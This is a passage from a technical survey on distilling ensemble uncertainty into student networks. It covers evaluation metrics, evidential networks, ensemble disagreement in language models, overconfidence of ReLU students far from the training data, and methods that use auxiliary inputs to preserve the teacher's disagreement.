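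Distillation reduced the root-mean-square error of the estimate from 0.327 with untrained drafts to 0.204, but its rank correlation with the reference rose only from 0.878 to 0.917. A single trained draft, run three times with noise in its weights, did almost as well as six separate drafts, with an error of 0.212.

None of this helped detect wrong answers. The AUROC for detecting them was 0.785 with untrained drafts, 0.784 with trained ones and 0.782 with TokUR, a method that perturbs the target itself. When a logistic regression converted the scores to probabilities of a mistake, their calibration error was 5.8% with distillation and 7.6% without it.

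The compute required depends on the size of the drafts. If compute is proportional to parameters, three runs of the 8B target take 24 units. Six 3B drafts and one run of the target take 26, slightly more, even though the drafts are meant to reduce compute. With six 1B drafts, the total falls to 14 and the AUROC is 0.778. Park, Yeom and colleagues call the added compute negligible because the drafts already run during speculative decoding, but a system that uses one draft would have to run five more.

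This use of distillation differs from compressing an ensemble into one student. The drafts remain an ensemble, so their disagreement can be measured directly and doesn't have to fit into one network's output, but the large model and all the drafts have to run for every token. The typical error with drafts is adding disagreement that the target never had, while a compressed student tends to lose some that was present in its teacher.

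### Uncertainty in ordinary distillation

Most language-model distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote and isn't designed to preserve uncertainty. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) studies this case and separates the spread of one student's predictions from the variation between students across repeated distillation runs. Ideally, the spread would match the teacher's and the variation between students would be zero.

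On a dataset of handwritten digits, student and teacher had nearly the same accuracy and average entropy, both for logistic regression and for small neural networks. The same was true on several other classification datasets. But each experiment had only one teacher, so the results don't show whether ordinary distillation preserves disagreement between teachers. The students were also trained only on the teacher's top label for each image, so they can't have copied its confidence. They probably became about as confident as the teacher because they were similar models trained on nearly the same labels. Similar average entropy also doesn't show that student and teacher were uncertain about the same images.

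Cui and Pei distilled GPT-2, a model from 2019, into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions with free-form answers. To measure how much a model's answers varied, they converted sampled answers to numerical vectors that represent their meaning. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's in one experiment, but slightly more in another, where every student had the same starting weights and the same teacher answers.

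Cui and Pei attribute the narrowing to training with a single sampled answer per question, but this can't be the whole explanation, because single samples can be enough when many questions are alike. If the teacher answers "yes" 70% of the time, a student trained on one answer to each of 1,000 similar questions gets about 700 yeses and can learn the right proportion. Narrowing is more likely when each question is distinctive and the student can memorise its single answer.

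Small random changes to DistilGPT2's weights before distillation also produced substantially different students, so test results for one student may not hold for another trained by the same procedure.

Cui and Pei's first remedy is to collect several teacher responses to each input. In regression, they average k responses, which divides the variance of the training target by k and makes the students more alike. Averaging treats the teacher's spread as noise to remove, though, which is the opposite of what distribution distillation needs. For language models, one can keep the responses separate and train on all of them:

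$$L=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln q(y_i|x)$$

Using five responses instead of one raised the R² between the teacher's and student's noise from 0.07 to 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. Also giving more weight to teacher and student estimates that vary less raised it to 0.15, the same as for a model fine-tuned without distillation.

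## How preserved uncertainty is measured

A student network can lose the disagreement among the ensemble's members, show too much or too little of it, or show it on the wrong inputs. Most published scores detect only some of these faults, so an evaluation needs to answer four separate questions.

| Question | Suitable score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average prediction calibrated? | Expected calibration error, negative log-likelihood | Any change in disagreement that leaves the average alone |
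| Is the disagreement as large as the teacher's? | Average absolute difference in mutual information | Whether the fault lies in the scale or in the order of the inputs |
| Does the student rank inputs as the teacher does? | Rank correlation and, less directly, AUROC | Disagreement of the wrong size |
| Does the uncertainty predict actual errors? | Rejection curve | Whether the errors come from noise or from lack of knowledge |

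Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the student and teacher rank the inputs by uncertainty in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. AUROC measures preserved uncertainty less directly because it compares the student's uncertainty with labels such as "familiar" and "unfamiliar", not with the teacher's. This is how the Laplace translation student could have a higher AUROC than the ensemble it learned from.

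### An example with invented values

The values in the next table are invented. Suppose a teacher and two students are tested on three familiar and three unfamiliar inputs, and all three models give one of two classes an average probability of 0.8 for every input. Only their mutual information, measured in nats, differs.

| | Teacher | Shrunken student | Shuffled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
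| Familiar input 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Familiar input 3 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Unfamiliar input 1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar input 2 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.40 |
| Unfamiliar input 3 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| Average absolute difference from teacher | 0 | 0.144 | 0.187 |
| Rank correlation with teacher | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |

The shrunken student has a perfect AUROC but only a tenth of the teacher's disagreement. The shuffled student has the right average disagreement, but on the wrong inputs. Calibration error on test data doesn't reveal either fault, because all three models have the same average predictions.

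With an alarm threshold of 0.1 nats, the teacher flags exactly the three unfamiliar inputs. The shrunken student flags no inputs. The shuffled student flags two familiar inputs and only one of the unfamiliar ones.

The absolute difference reveals both faults but doesn't distinguish them. It also needs a baseline, because a student that always reported zero would score 0.16 here, better than the shuffled student. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) uses a more informative pair of measures to compare two estimates of mutual information: the slope of a line through the origin and the rank correlation. The shrunken student would have a slope of 0.1 and a rank correlation of 1, so multiplying its output by ten would correct it, whereas no rescaling would correct the shuffled student.

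### Whether uncertainty predicts error

To draw a rejection curve, one sorts the test inputs by uncertainty, discards the most uncertain ones step by step, and plots the accuracy or loss on the rest. The area under the curve summarises it. A more accurate model gets a better area even if its uncertainty is useless, so Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, normalise the area under the loss curve:

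$$\text{normalised area}=\frac{\text{area}-\text{area}_{\text{best}}}{\text{area}_{\text{random}}-\text{area}_{\text{best}}}$$

Here 0 means the best possible order for that model's predictions and 1 means a random order.

The right score for rejection is total uncertainty, which a mean-distilled student already provides. The gain from using an ensemble can also be small. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) benchmarked more than 20 uncertainty methods in their software package *probly*. On ImageNet, a single network had an area under the accuracy curve of 0.927, compared with 0.935 for an ensemble of ten.

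Testing the epistemic part alone requires measuring regret, which is the model's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Suppose 60% of people would label an image "cat" and 40% "dog", and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1). Its expected log loss is 0.984 nats. Even a perfect model would have an expected loss of 0.673 nats, the entropy of (0.6, 0.4), so the regret is 0.311 nats. For log loss, regret is the KL divergence from the true label distribution to the prediction. An ideal Bayesian model's mutual information equals its expected regret given its training data, so regret is the natural check on mutual information.

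Most datasets have one label per input, which doesn't reveal the true label distribution. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets with repeated labels, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The annotators' votes only approximate the true distribution, but they allow a direct estimate.

A student could copy the teacher's mutual information exactly, which is the usual aim of distillation, and still have a worse normalised area for regret than the teacher. This is because the student makes some mistakes of its own, where its average prediction departs from the teacher's, and nothing in its training makes its disagreement rise on those inputs.

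### What out-of-distribution detection measures

Most of the evidence for distribution distillation consists of AUROC figures for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Paplhám and colleagues object that the ideal score for this task isn't epistemic uncertainty at all. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible detector ranks inputs by

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

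where the numerator is the density of out-of-distribution inputs at x and the denominator is the density of in-distribution ones. Labels and predictions appear nowhere in this ratio. A digit written in red ink may have a very high ratio if all the training digits were black, even though the classifier reads it correctly. An ordinary-looking 7 that the classifier takes for a 1 has a low ratio and a high regret. Collecting more training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it leaves the ratio unchanged.

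This matters because the same methods mostly don't do well on both tests. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H by how well their epistemic scores identified regret, then by how well the same scores detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. Chance variation between training runs can't explain these low correlations, since two runs of the regret test ranked the methods almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). On a group of datasets from microscopy, biology and similar fields, the median correlation between the rankings was 0.21. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, on face photographs, where the task was to estimate age. They also depended on the loss, ranging from 0.22 to 0.53 with two other losses on CIFAR-10H.

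Rejection curves agreed with the regret test much better (a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H), but only because total loss and regret ordered the images nearly the same way there. Such a dataset can't show whether a method separates noise from lack of knowledge. On one dataset of tree photographs, with networks trained on the annotators' full distributions, the two orders differed more, and the correlation between the rankings from the two tests fell to 0.25.

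The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues shows that a good AUROC may depend little on disagreement. The first column gives the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, and the others give AUROC. Higher is better in every column.

| | Rejection, ImageNet | Similar images, ImageNet | Very different images, ImageNet | Very different images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
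| Single network, adjusted temperature | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.919 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| Same ensemble, interval score | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.952 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.887 |

Adjusting one network's temperature after training changes its confidence by a single number and creates no disagreement. On similar ImageNet images, this was enough to overtake the ensemble. (The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, so the ensemble there may disagree less than one trained from scratch.)

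Both ensemble rows use the same networks, and switching to the interval score raised all three AUROC figures. This makes it more likely that part of the interval-valued student's advantage over its teacher came from the score.

A third common test, choosing which examples to label next, has the same problem. On a synthetic tabular dataset, Hofman and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over the course of labeling. A single network with randomly chosen examples averaged 0.875, while an ensemble averaged 0.783 with examples chosen by epistemic uncertainty and 0.857 with examples chosen by total uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble averaged 0.843 with either score. Paplhám and colleagues could calculate the exact regret from repeated labels, but choosing examples by it worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse, on most of their image datasets. A label is most useful if it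 improves predictions on many other inputs, and the regret at one input doesn't measure that.

If a system's task is to flag unfamiliar inputs, the relevant score is AUROC for out-of-distribution detection, tested on realistic unfamiliar inputs. But this score doesn't measure whether the student's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong.

### Dirichlet networks without a teacher

The last two rows of the table show networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, as a Dirichlet student does, but learn from labels without an ensemble. This approach, evidential deep learning, is attractive because it needs only one training run. In the benchmark, both networks did worse than an ordinary single network in every column, and the posterior network had the lowest AUROC of any method on ImageNet. On very different images, five methods had a lower AUROC than the evidential network. The benchmark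 includes no distilled students.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, explain why such networks might fail. (This is not the group that built the depth-estimation student.) They show that several popular training objectives, despite their different motivations, are equivalent to one another. For an input x with label y, a common form is

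$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))}\big[-\ln\pi_y\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The first term rewards predicting the label, and the second pulls the output towards a flat Dirichlet. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output is

$$\alpha_c(x)=1+\frac{p(c|x)}{\lambda}$$

where p(c|x) is the true probability of class c. The size of the training set doesn't appear in this formula. The spread of the Dirichlet depends on λ, a constant that the engineer chooses.

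The smudged digit that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 can be treated as a two-class problem. With λ = 0.1, both concentrations should be 6, which gives a mutual information of 0.040 nats. With λ = 0.01, both should be 51, which gives 0.005 nats. These values stay the same whether the network is trained on a thousand such digits or a billion, although epistemic uncertainty should approach zero as examples accumulate. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ. It is 0.653 nats with λ = 0.1 and 0.688 nats with λ = 0.01, while the true value is 0.693 nats.

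Shen and colleagues checked this by training evidential networks on datasets of increasing size. Accuracy on test data rose, but the average mutual information hardly changed. The theorem describes the ideal output on familiar inputs, so it doesn't rule out higher uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues argue that these networks can detect unfamiliar inputs but that their outputs don't measure knowledge. They found that smaller values of λ always improved detection on CIFAR-10, which is hard to explain if λ describes anything about the data.

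The proxy loss of Ryabinin and colleagues has the same two terms, but with the ensemble's average prediction in place of the label and 1/β₀ in place of λ. Unlike λ, which is the same for every input, β₀ comes from the ensemble's disagreement on each input. The teacher ensemble therefore adds information about how much the prediction would change if someone trained the network again, which a label of a single outcome doesn't contain.

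Shen and colleagues therefore recommend distillation as the best use of a Dirichlet output. They tested the original Dirichlet student, which learns from an ordinary ensemble, a student of a network with random dropout, and a new student of a bootstrap ensemble, whose members are each trained on a different random subset of the data. The students of the ordinary and bootstrap ensembles were better than six evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images and the models' own mistakes, especially on CIFAR-100. The bootstrap student's epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew. Given the objections to detection tests, this is the more direct evidence. The drawback of distilling an ensemble is having to train all its members.

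### What the teacher's disagreement leaves out

Even a student that matched its teacher on every score would have only the teacher's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The networks in a deep ensemble train on the same dataset with different random numbers, so their disagreement doesn't include the variation that would come from training on a different sample of data from the same source.

Jain and Bates measured how much is missing. They made several versions of each training set by giving the examples random weights, and trained a whole ensemble on each version, which took 100 networks for CIFAR-10. (Random weights keep every example in the training set, unlike the usual resampling.) If p_{d,s} is the prediction of the network trained on dataset version d with random seed s, and p̄_d is the average over seeds, the full mutual information splits into two parts:

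$$\mathrm{MI}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_d\big[H(\bar p_d)\big]}_{\text{choice of data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_d\big[H(\bar p_d)-\mathbb{E}_s[H(p_{d,s})]\big]}_{\text{training randomness}}$$

The table compares the data part and an ordinary ensemble's mutual information against the training-randomness part. The first two columns are slopes, so a value of 1 would mean equal size.

| | Data part | Ordinary ensemble | Rank correlation of ordinary ensemble |
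|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

An ordinary ensemble thus captures most of the uncertainty from training randomness, which is the larger part. Combining the slopes suggests, very roughly, that it captures 78% of the full mutual information on CIFAR-10 and 54% on the skin lesions. Jain and Bates use this to explain the success of deep ensembles. The result also suggests that a teacher trained on reweighted data would give a student more to learn, particularly when data are scarce.

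Their theory assumes that some setting of the network's parameters gives the true probabilities. Under this and other conditions, mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n for n training examples, as epistemic uncertainty should. But if the network is too small to represent the true probabilities, all the members can make the same error. For example, if the right next word has a true probability of 0.9 and every member gives it 0.2, the mutual information is zero.

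Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated the size of this shared error. They started from the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, E, and split the rest of the members' average loss:

$$\bar L-E=\underbrace{\bar L-L_{\text{ensemble}}}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{ensemble}}-E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part is how much the error falls when the members are combined by averaging their log-probabilities. It equals the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to the members, so it measures their disagreement and is closely related to mutual information. The invisible part is the error that remains.

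Nobody knows E exactly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues considered values between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte of text. The table gives the visible share at both limits for the smallest and largest models in three families, with a correction for the number of ensemble members.

| Model family and parameters | Visible part (nats per byte) | Visible share, E = 0.334 | Visible share, E = 0.260 |
|---|---|---|---|
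| Pythia, 14 million | 0.047 | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Pythia, 405 million | 0.030 | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| DataDecide, 7 million | 0.038 | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| DataDecide, 1.3 billion | 0.021 | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.031 | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 14.4% | 8.7% |

By this accounting, roughly nine tenths of what the models could still learn about ordinary web text doesn't show up as disagreement, even between separately trained networks. The share that does show up is larger in bigger models because the rest shrinks faster. In the Delphi family, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement to about 63% of its former size and the rest to about 47%. A student distilled from bigger models therefore has a weaker disagreement signal to copy.

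Disagreement could still be useful for ranking even if it reveals only a small share of the epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used larger models to estimate the reducible loss at each point in a text. For the larger public models, disagreement predicted this loss better than entropy did.

The figures are less favourable for the teachers that language-model students actually have, which usually share one pretrained network. In experiments with small models that predict text byte by byte, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let members share the first part of training and then continue separately. If b/T is the shared fraction of training, the share of disagreement lost was about

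$$0.857\,(b/T)^{0.445}$$

Members that split halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement found among fully separate networks. Extrapolating to a split in the last tenth of training gives a loss of 82%. Training only low-rank additions (LoRA) after the split reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. A penalty that pushed the members apart increased disagreement but made each member worse, which cancelled most of the extra benefit from combining them.

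## What students do far from the training data

Distillation trains a student to match its teacher on the transfer set but does not directly constrain its outputs on other inputs. Two students can fit a set of animal photographs equally well and give opposite outputs for an X-ray. Training does not directly constrain the ensemble's members outside their training data either, so they extrapolate differently and disagree there. A student produces only one extrapolation, and its uncertainty estimate for the X-ray is part of that extrapolation, so the estimate can easily be too low.

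The usual transfer set makes this worse because it consists of the inputs on which the members agree most. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) compared eight classifiers' predictions for randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images and found them nearly identical (*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*). A student trained on such predictions gets few examples of disagreement, so it can reach a low loss by always predicting agreement. This may explain why Hydra kept only about 7% of its ensemble's mutual information on test images.

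### Logits along a straight line

Very far from the data, the behaviour of many students follows from their architecture. Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Suppose an input moves in a straight line, and let t be the distance travelled. The input to each first-layer unit is then a linear function of t, so it crosses zero at most once. After the last of these crossings, every first-layer unit is either permanently off or linear in t. The second layer now receives linear functions of t, so the same argument applies to it, and then to each later layer. A network has finitely many units, so beyond some distance no unit switches again and every logit follows a straight line:

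$$z_c(t)=a_c+b_c\,t$$

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for lines through the origin. They also showed that in almost every direction, one class's logit has the largest slope, so its lead over the other logits keeps growing and its softmax probability tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in every direction, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. Raising the softmax temperature makes all the slopes smaller but doesn't change the limit.

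### Why a Dirichlet student becomes certain

A Dirichlet student's average prediction is the softmax of its logits, so it also tends to certainty, and its entropy tends to zero. Mutual information can never exceed this entropy, so it tends to zero too:

$$\mathrm{MI}\le H(\bar p)\to 0$$

For example, suppose the logits for three classes are (2t, t, 0). At t = 1, the total entropy is 0.83 nats and the mutual information is 0.08 nats. At t = 5, they are about 0.04 and 0.00004 nats. The student's epistemic uncertainty falls toward zero as the input moves away from the training data.

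Each ensemble member also gives one class a probability near 1 far from the training data, but the members can disagree on which class. If two of four members predict the first class, one the second and one the third, their average prediction is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which has an entropy of 1.04 nats. The members' own entropies are close to zero, so the mutual information is also 1.04 nats. A student with logits of (10, 5, 0) can't come close to this value, because its total entropy is only 0.04 nats.

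Far from the training data, an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty approaches the entropy of its members' votes, which is zero when they all agree. If five members chose independently and at random, they would all agree once in 16 times with two classes and once in 10,000 times with ten. Real members share their architecture and data, so they may agree more often. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty on extreme inputs. In their tests on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, ensembles were poor at distinguishing random noise from the states they had trained on, and a student that copied such an ensemble perfectly would be equally poor at it.

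A Dirichlet student's logits could also all fall as t grows. With logits of (−5, −10, −15), the concentrations are tiny and the Dirichlet is as spread out as its average allows. But its average is the same as before, so the mutual information is still at most 0.04 nats. Reverse mutual information, which the translation experiments used, has no such limit. For very small concentrations it is roughly (K − 1)/α₀, or about 295 nats here. However, it tends to zero if any logit rises, and the training loss doesn't control whether logits rise or fall outside the transfer set.

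### Outputs that can escape the limit

Some Dirichlet students add 1 to every concentration. If all the logits fall, the concentrations approach 1 and the mutual information approaches the highest value the student's output allows, which is 0.37 nats for ten classes. If any logit rises, the mutual information still tends to zero.

Far from the training data, the student's total entropy depends on how it computes its concentrations from its logits. With 1 + exp(z), the class whose logit rises fastest ends up with all the probability, so the total entropy approaches zero. The language-model student in Nemani and colleagues' work uses 1 + ln(1 + exp(z)), which grows only linearly. As t grows, logits of (10t, 5t, 0) then give an average prediction that approaches (2/3, 1/3, 0), with a total entropy of 0.64 nats. But the total concentration also keeps growing, so all of this uncertainty ends up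 counted as noise in the data.

The heads of a multi-head student can still disagree far from the training data, because each head and the shared body together form a ReLU network. Charpentier and colleagues prove that a ReLU body's features grow without bound along almost every ray from the origin if its outer linear maps have linearly independent rows. Heads that use these features can assign probabilities near 1 to different classes.

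For example, suppose two heads choose between two classes using two features, u and v. The first head's logit difference is u − v, and the second's is u − 1.2v. If the features are (t, 0.9t), these differences are 0.1t and −0.08t. At t = 1, both heads split their probability almost evenly, and the mutual information is 0.001 nats. At t = 100, they put nearly all their probability on opposite classes, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. But if the features are (t, 0.5t), both heads put nearly all their probability on the first class when t is large. At large t, the heads disagree only when v/u lies between 0.83 and 1, and this range would be even narrower if their weights were more alike. The heads can therefore still disagree far from the training data, but training on inputs where the ensemble members agree does little to keep the heads' weights apart.

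The latent factor student of Park, Lee and colleagues can also keep its epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, for a related reason. The network outputs both the average logits and the factor loadings, so both can grow in proportion to distance. If the average logit difference between two classes stays equal to the standard deviation of that difference, about 84% of the sampled members approach a probability of 1 for one class, and the other 16% do so for the other class. The epistemic uncertainty then approaches 0.44 nats. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) describes the same effect in Bayesian neural networks, whose confidence tends to a constant below 1.

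The next table summarises the limits for classifiers built from ReLUs.

| Model | Mutual information in the far limit |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | Entropy of the members' votes |
| Dirichlet student, concentrations exp(z) | 0 |
| Dirichlet student, 1 added to concentrations | 0 if any logit rises; the maximum for that output if all fall |
| Multi-head student | Entropy of the heads' votes |
| Latent factor student | A constant that depends on the direction |

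In regression, the ensemble members' means become straight lines with different slopes far from the training data, so the epistemic variance grows with the square of the distance t. If two members have slopes 2 and 3, it grows as t²/4. A student that outputs the logarithm of this variance also becomes a straight line there, so its predicted variance either grows exponentially or shrinks toward zero.

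### Architectures with a guarantee

A different architecture can make high uncertainty far from the data certain. The logits of a radial basis function network are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points:

$$z_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\,\exp\big(-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2\big)$$

Far from every training point, all the logits approach zero and the prediction approaches an even split across the classes. Hein and colleagues calculate the distance required. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weight differences that sum to at most 10, a distance of 2.2 from the nearest training point keeps every class's probability within 0.01 of 0.1. If a Dirichlet student used these logits, its concentrations would all approach 1 and its mutual information would approach 0.37 nats.

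*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a second network that estimates whether the input is in-distribution. The combined classifier provably becomes less confident as an input moves away from the training data. Posterior networks, which estimate how common an input's features were in training, have a similar guarantee under certain assumptions. They also detected the noise in Charpentier and colleagues' control tasks well.

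These guarantees apply only to extreme inputs, not to ordinary images of things absent from the training data. A posterior network detected such images poorly in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues.

### Bounded images and normalisation layers

An image can't move infinitely far from the training data, because its pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. A ray from the all-black image, for example, ends when the brightest pixel reaches its maximum. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, although confident predictions on meaningless images can still occur. The Dirichlet students of 2019 had too much uncertainty on unfamiliar photographs, so those photographs were evidently not in the region the limit describes.

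The theorem is more relevant to measurements without a natural maximum. If a model trained on masses between 1 and 5 kilograms receives one in grams, the input is a thousand times too large and may well fall in the model's outer linear region.

Some types of normalisation layer can also change the limit. Batch normalisation, which the students of 2019 used, rescales features with fixed statistics once training is over, so the logits still become linear. Layer normalisation rescales the features of each input separately, so making an input a thousand times larger may hardly change what the next layer receives. The logits then approach finite values, and the student's uncertainty doesn't have to vanish, though it isn't guaranteed to be high. Language models usually use layer normalisation, and their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the far limit has little relevance to them.

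### The spiral and the ring

Students can also be overconfident at moderate distances, where the far limit may not yet apply. Malinin and colleagues tested this on points in a plane, where they could map the uncertainty everywhere. The data had three classes, each a spiral arm of 1,000 training points. The arms became noisier towards their outer ends, so the classes overlapped in places. The teacher was an ensemble of 100 networks, and the Dirichlet student learned from its predictions on the training points.

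The student's error on test points was 12.5%, close to the ensemble's 12.4% and below a single network's 13.2%. Its aleatoric uncertainty was also high where the arms overlapped. Farther out, however, its mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, was low in some areas with no training data. The ensemble had no such areas.

Malinin and colleagues then sampled points from a thick ring far outside the spiral, ran the ensemble on them and added the results to the transfer set. The holes disappeared and the student's error hardly changed. The original student had therefore been able to represent the ensemble's disagreement but had lacked the examples to learn it.

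The ring worked because it covered the region the researchers examined. Beyond it, the training data again don't constrain the student's outputs, and if the student uses ReLUs, its mutual information must eventually fall to zero in almost every direction. A plane is easy to cover because a grid with ten points along each axis has only 100 points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the same kind of grid would need 10³⁰⁷² points.

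### Mean distillation on unfamiliar images

Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, found a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and distilled the ensemble's average prediction into a student of the same size. The student's negative log-likelihood and Brier score were about as good as the ensemble's on familiar test images, but the student was clearly more confident than the ensemble on photographs of house numbers.

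The problem therefore isn't specific to Dirichlet outputs. On unfamiliar inputs, a student can fail to match even the average prediction, which is the easiest part of the ensemble's output to copy.

Making the student deeper improved its negative log-likelihood on familiar images. To improve its behavior on unfamiliar ones, Englesson and Azizpour changed the targets. Engineers usually crop and mirror training images at random. According to Englesson and Azizpour, the student in ordinary distillation learns to match the teacher's prediction for the original image. They used the teacher's prediction for the altered image instead, which noticeably raised the student's entropy on house numbers. Stronger alterations, which usually harm ordinary training, helped the student. The only evidence on unfamiliar images is a set of entropy histograms for one dataset.

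Malinin and colleagues trained their students on images that had been flipped, shifted by up to four pixels or rotated by up to 15 degrees, but used the ensemble's predictions for the unaltered images as targets. Englesson and Azizpour advise against this. If the members disagreed more about a rotated image than about the original, the student learned to ignore the difference. Running the ensemble on the altered images might have improved the 2019 Dirichlet students without any new data, though this would have required running all 100 networks on every altered version.

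### Adding inputs from elsewhere

For images, auxiliary inputs serve the same purpose as the ring. The student learns to match the teacher's disagreement on each input, so nobody has to decide in advance which inputs count as out-of-distribution. If the ensemble members agree on an unfamiliar image, the student learns that agreement too.

In the 2019 image experiments, auxiliary images closed about 60% to 75% of the AUROC gap between the student's mutual information and the ensemble's for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but didn't help for TinyImageNet. The auxiliary images for TinyImageNet came from CIFAR-10 and may have been too different from the test images, or the ensemble's disagreement on them may have been uninformative.

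The effect of auxiliary data can be narrow, as a prior network in the same experiments shows. This comparison model outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as the student does, but has no teacher. It learns from labels on the main data and is trained to output a flat Dirichlet on every auxiliary image. The next table gives AUROC for models trained on TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary set. The score is the entropy of the prediction for the single network and mutual information for the other models.

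| Unfamiliar images | Single network | Prior network | Dirichlet student, auxiliary inputs | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 1.000 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.675 | 0.595 | 0.703 | 0.693 |

The prior network detected CIFAR-100 images perfectly but was worse than an ordinary network at detecting scenes, a weakness that a test on CIFAR-100 alone would have missed. CIFAR-100 images come from the same source as the auxiliary images and have the same low resolution, so the network had probably learned to recognise that kind of picture.

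The distilled student was trained on the same auxiliary images, but without such a contrast. Its targets came from the ensemble, which didn't disagree strongly about every CIFAR-10 image, so the student was less likely to learn to treat the style of these images as a sign of unfamiliarity. Matching the ensemble helps prevent this shortcut, but it also limits how much the student can gain.

Random noise is another source of auxiliary inputs. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on equal numbers of real and noise images, teaching them to be unsure about the noise, but the classifiers were still highly confident about inputs near the noise images. In an improved version, each training step searched around a noise image for the point where the classifier was most confident, and lowered the confidence there. The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and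 took 40 steps per image, so training took much longer. Training with this search reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets. Hein and colleagues did not distil an ensemble, but a student that learns only from sampled noise could also be overconfident near the samples.

### Searching for disagreement

Nam and colleagues looked for informative inputs close to the training data. Suppose two members each give a training image a 0.99 probability of being a cat. A small change to the image leaves the first member at 0.99 but lowers the second to 0.7. The mutual information is zero on the original image and about 0.10 nats on the changed one, so only the changed image shows a student how the members differ. Random noise rarely finds such changes, because most small changes to an image hardly affect the predictions.

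Their method uses a gradient to find a better direction. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a training image x and draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. Call these weights w.
2. Pick one ensemble member r at random and find the direction in which the weighted sum of its softened class probabilities rises fastest.
3. Move the image a small step η in that direction:

$$\tilde x = x+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}p_r(x)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}p_r(x)\big)\big\|}$$

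4. Run every member on the changed image and train each part of the student to match its own member there. Also train the student on the true label of the original image.

Nam and colleagues compute the gradient from a single ensemble member to save computation. They assume a direction that changes one member's prediction will also change the others', but in different ways. To check this, they computed the direction from a network outside the ensemble, and the members' disagreement still increased. Adding random noise to the images did not increase it.

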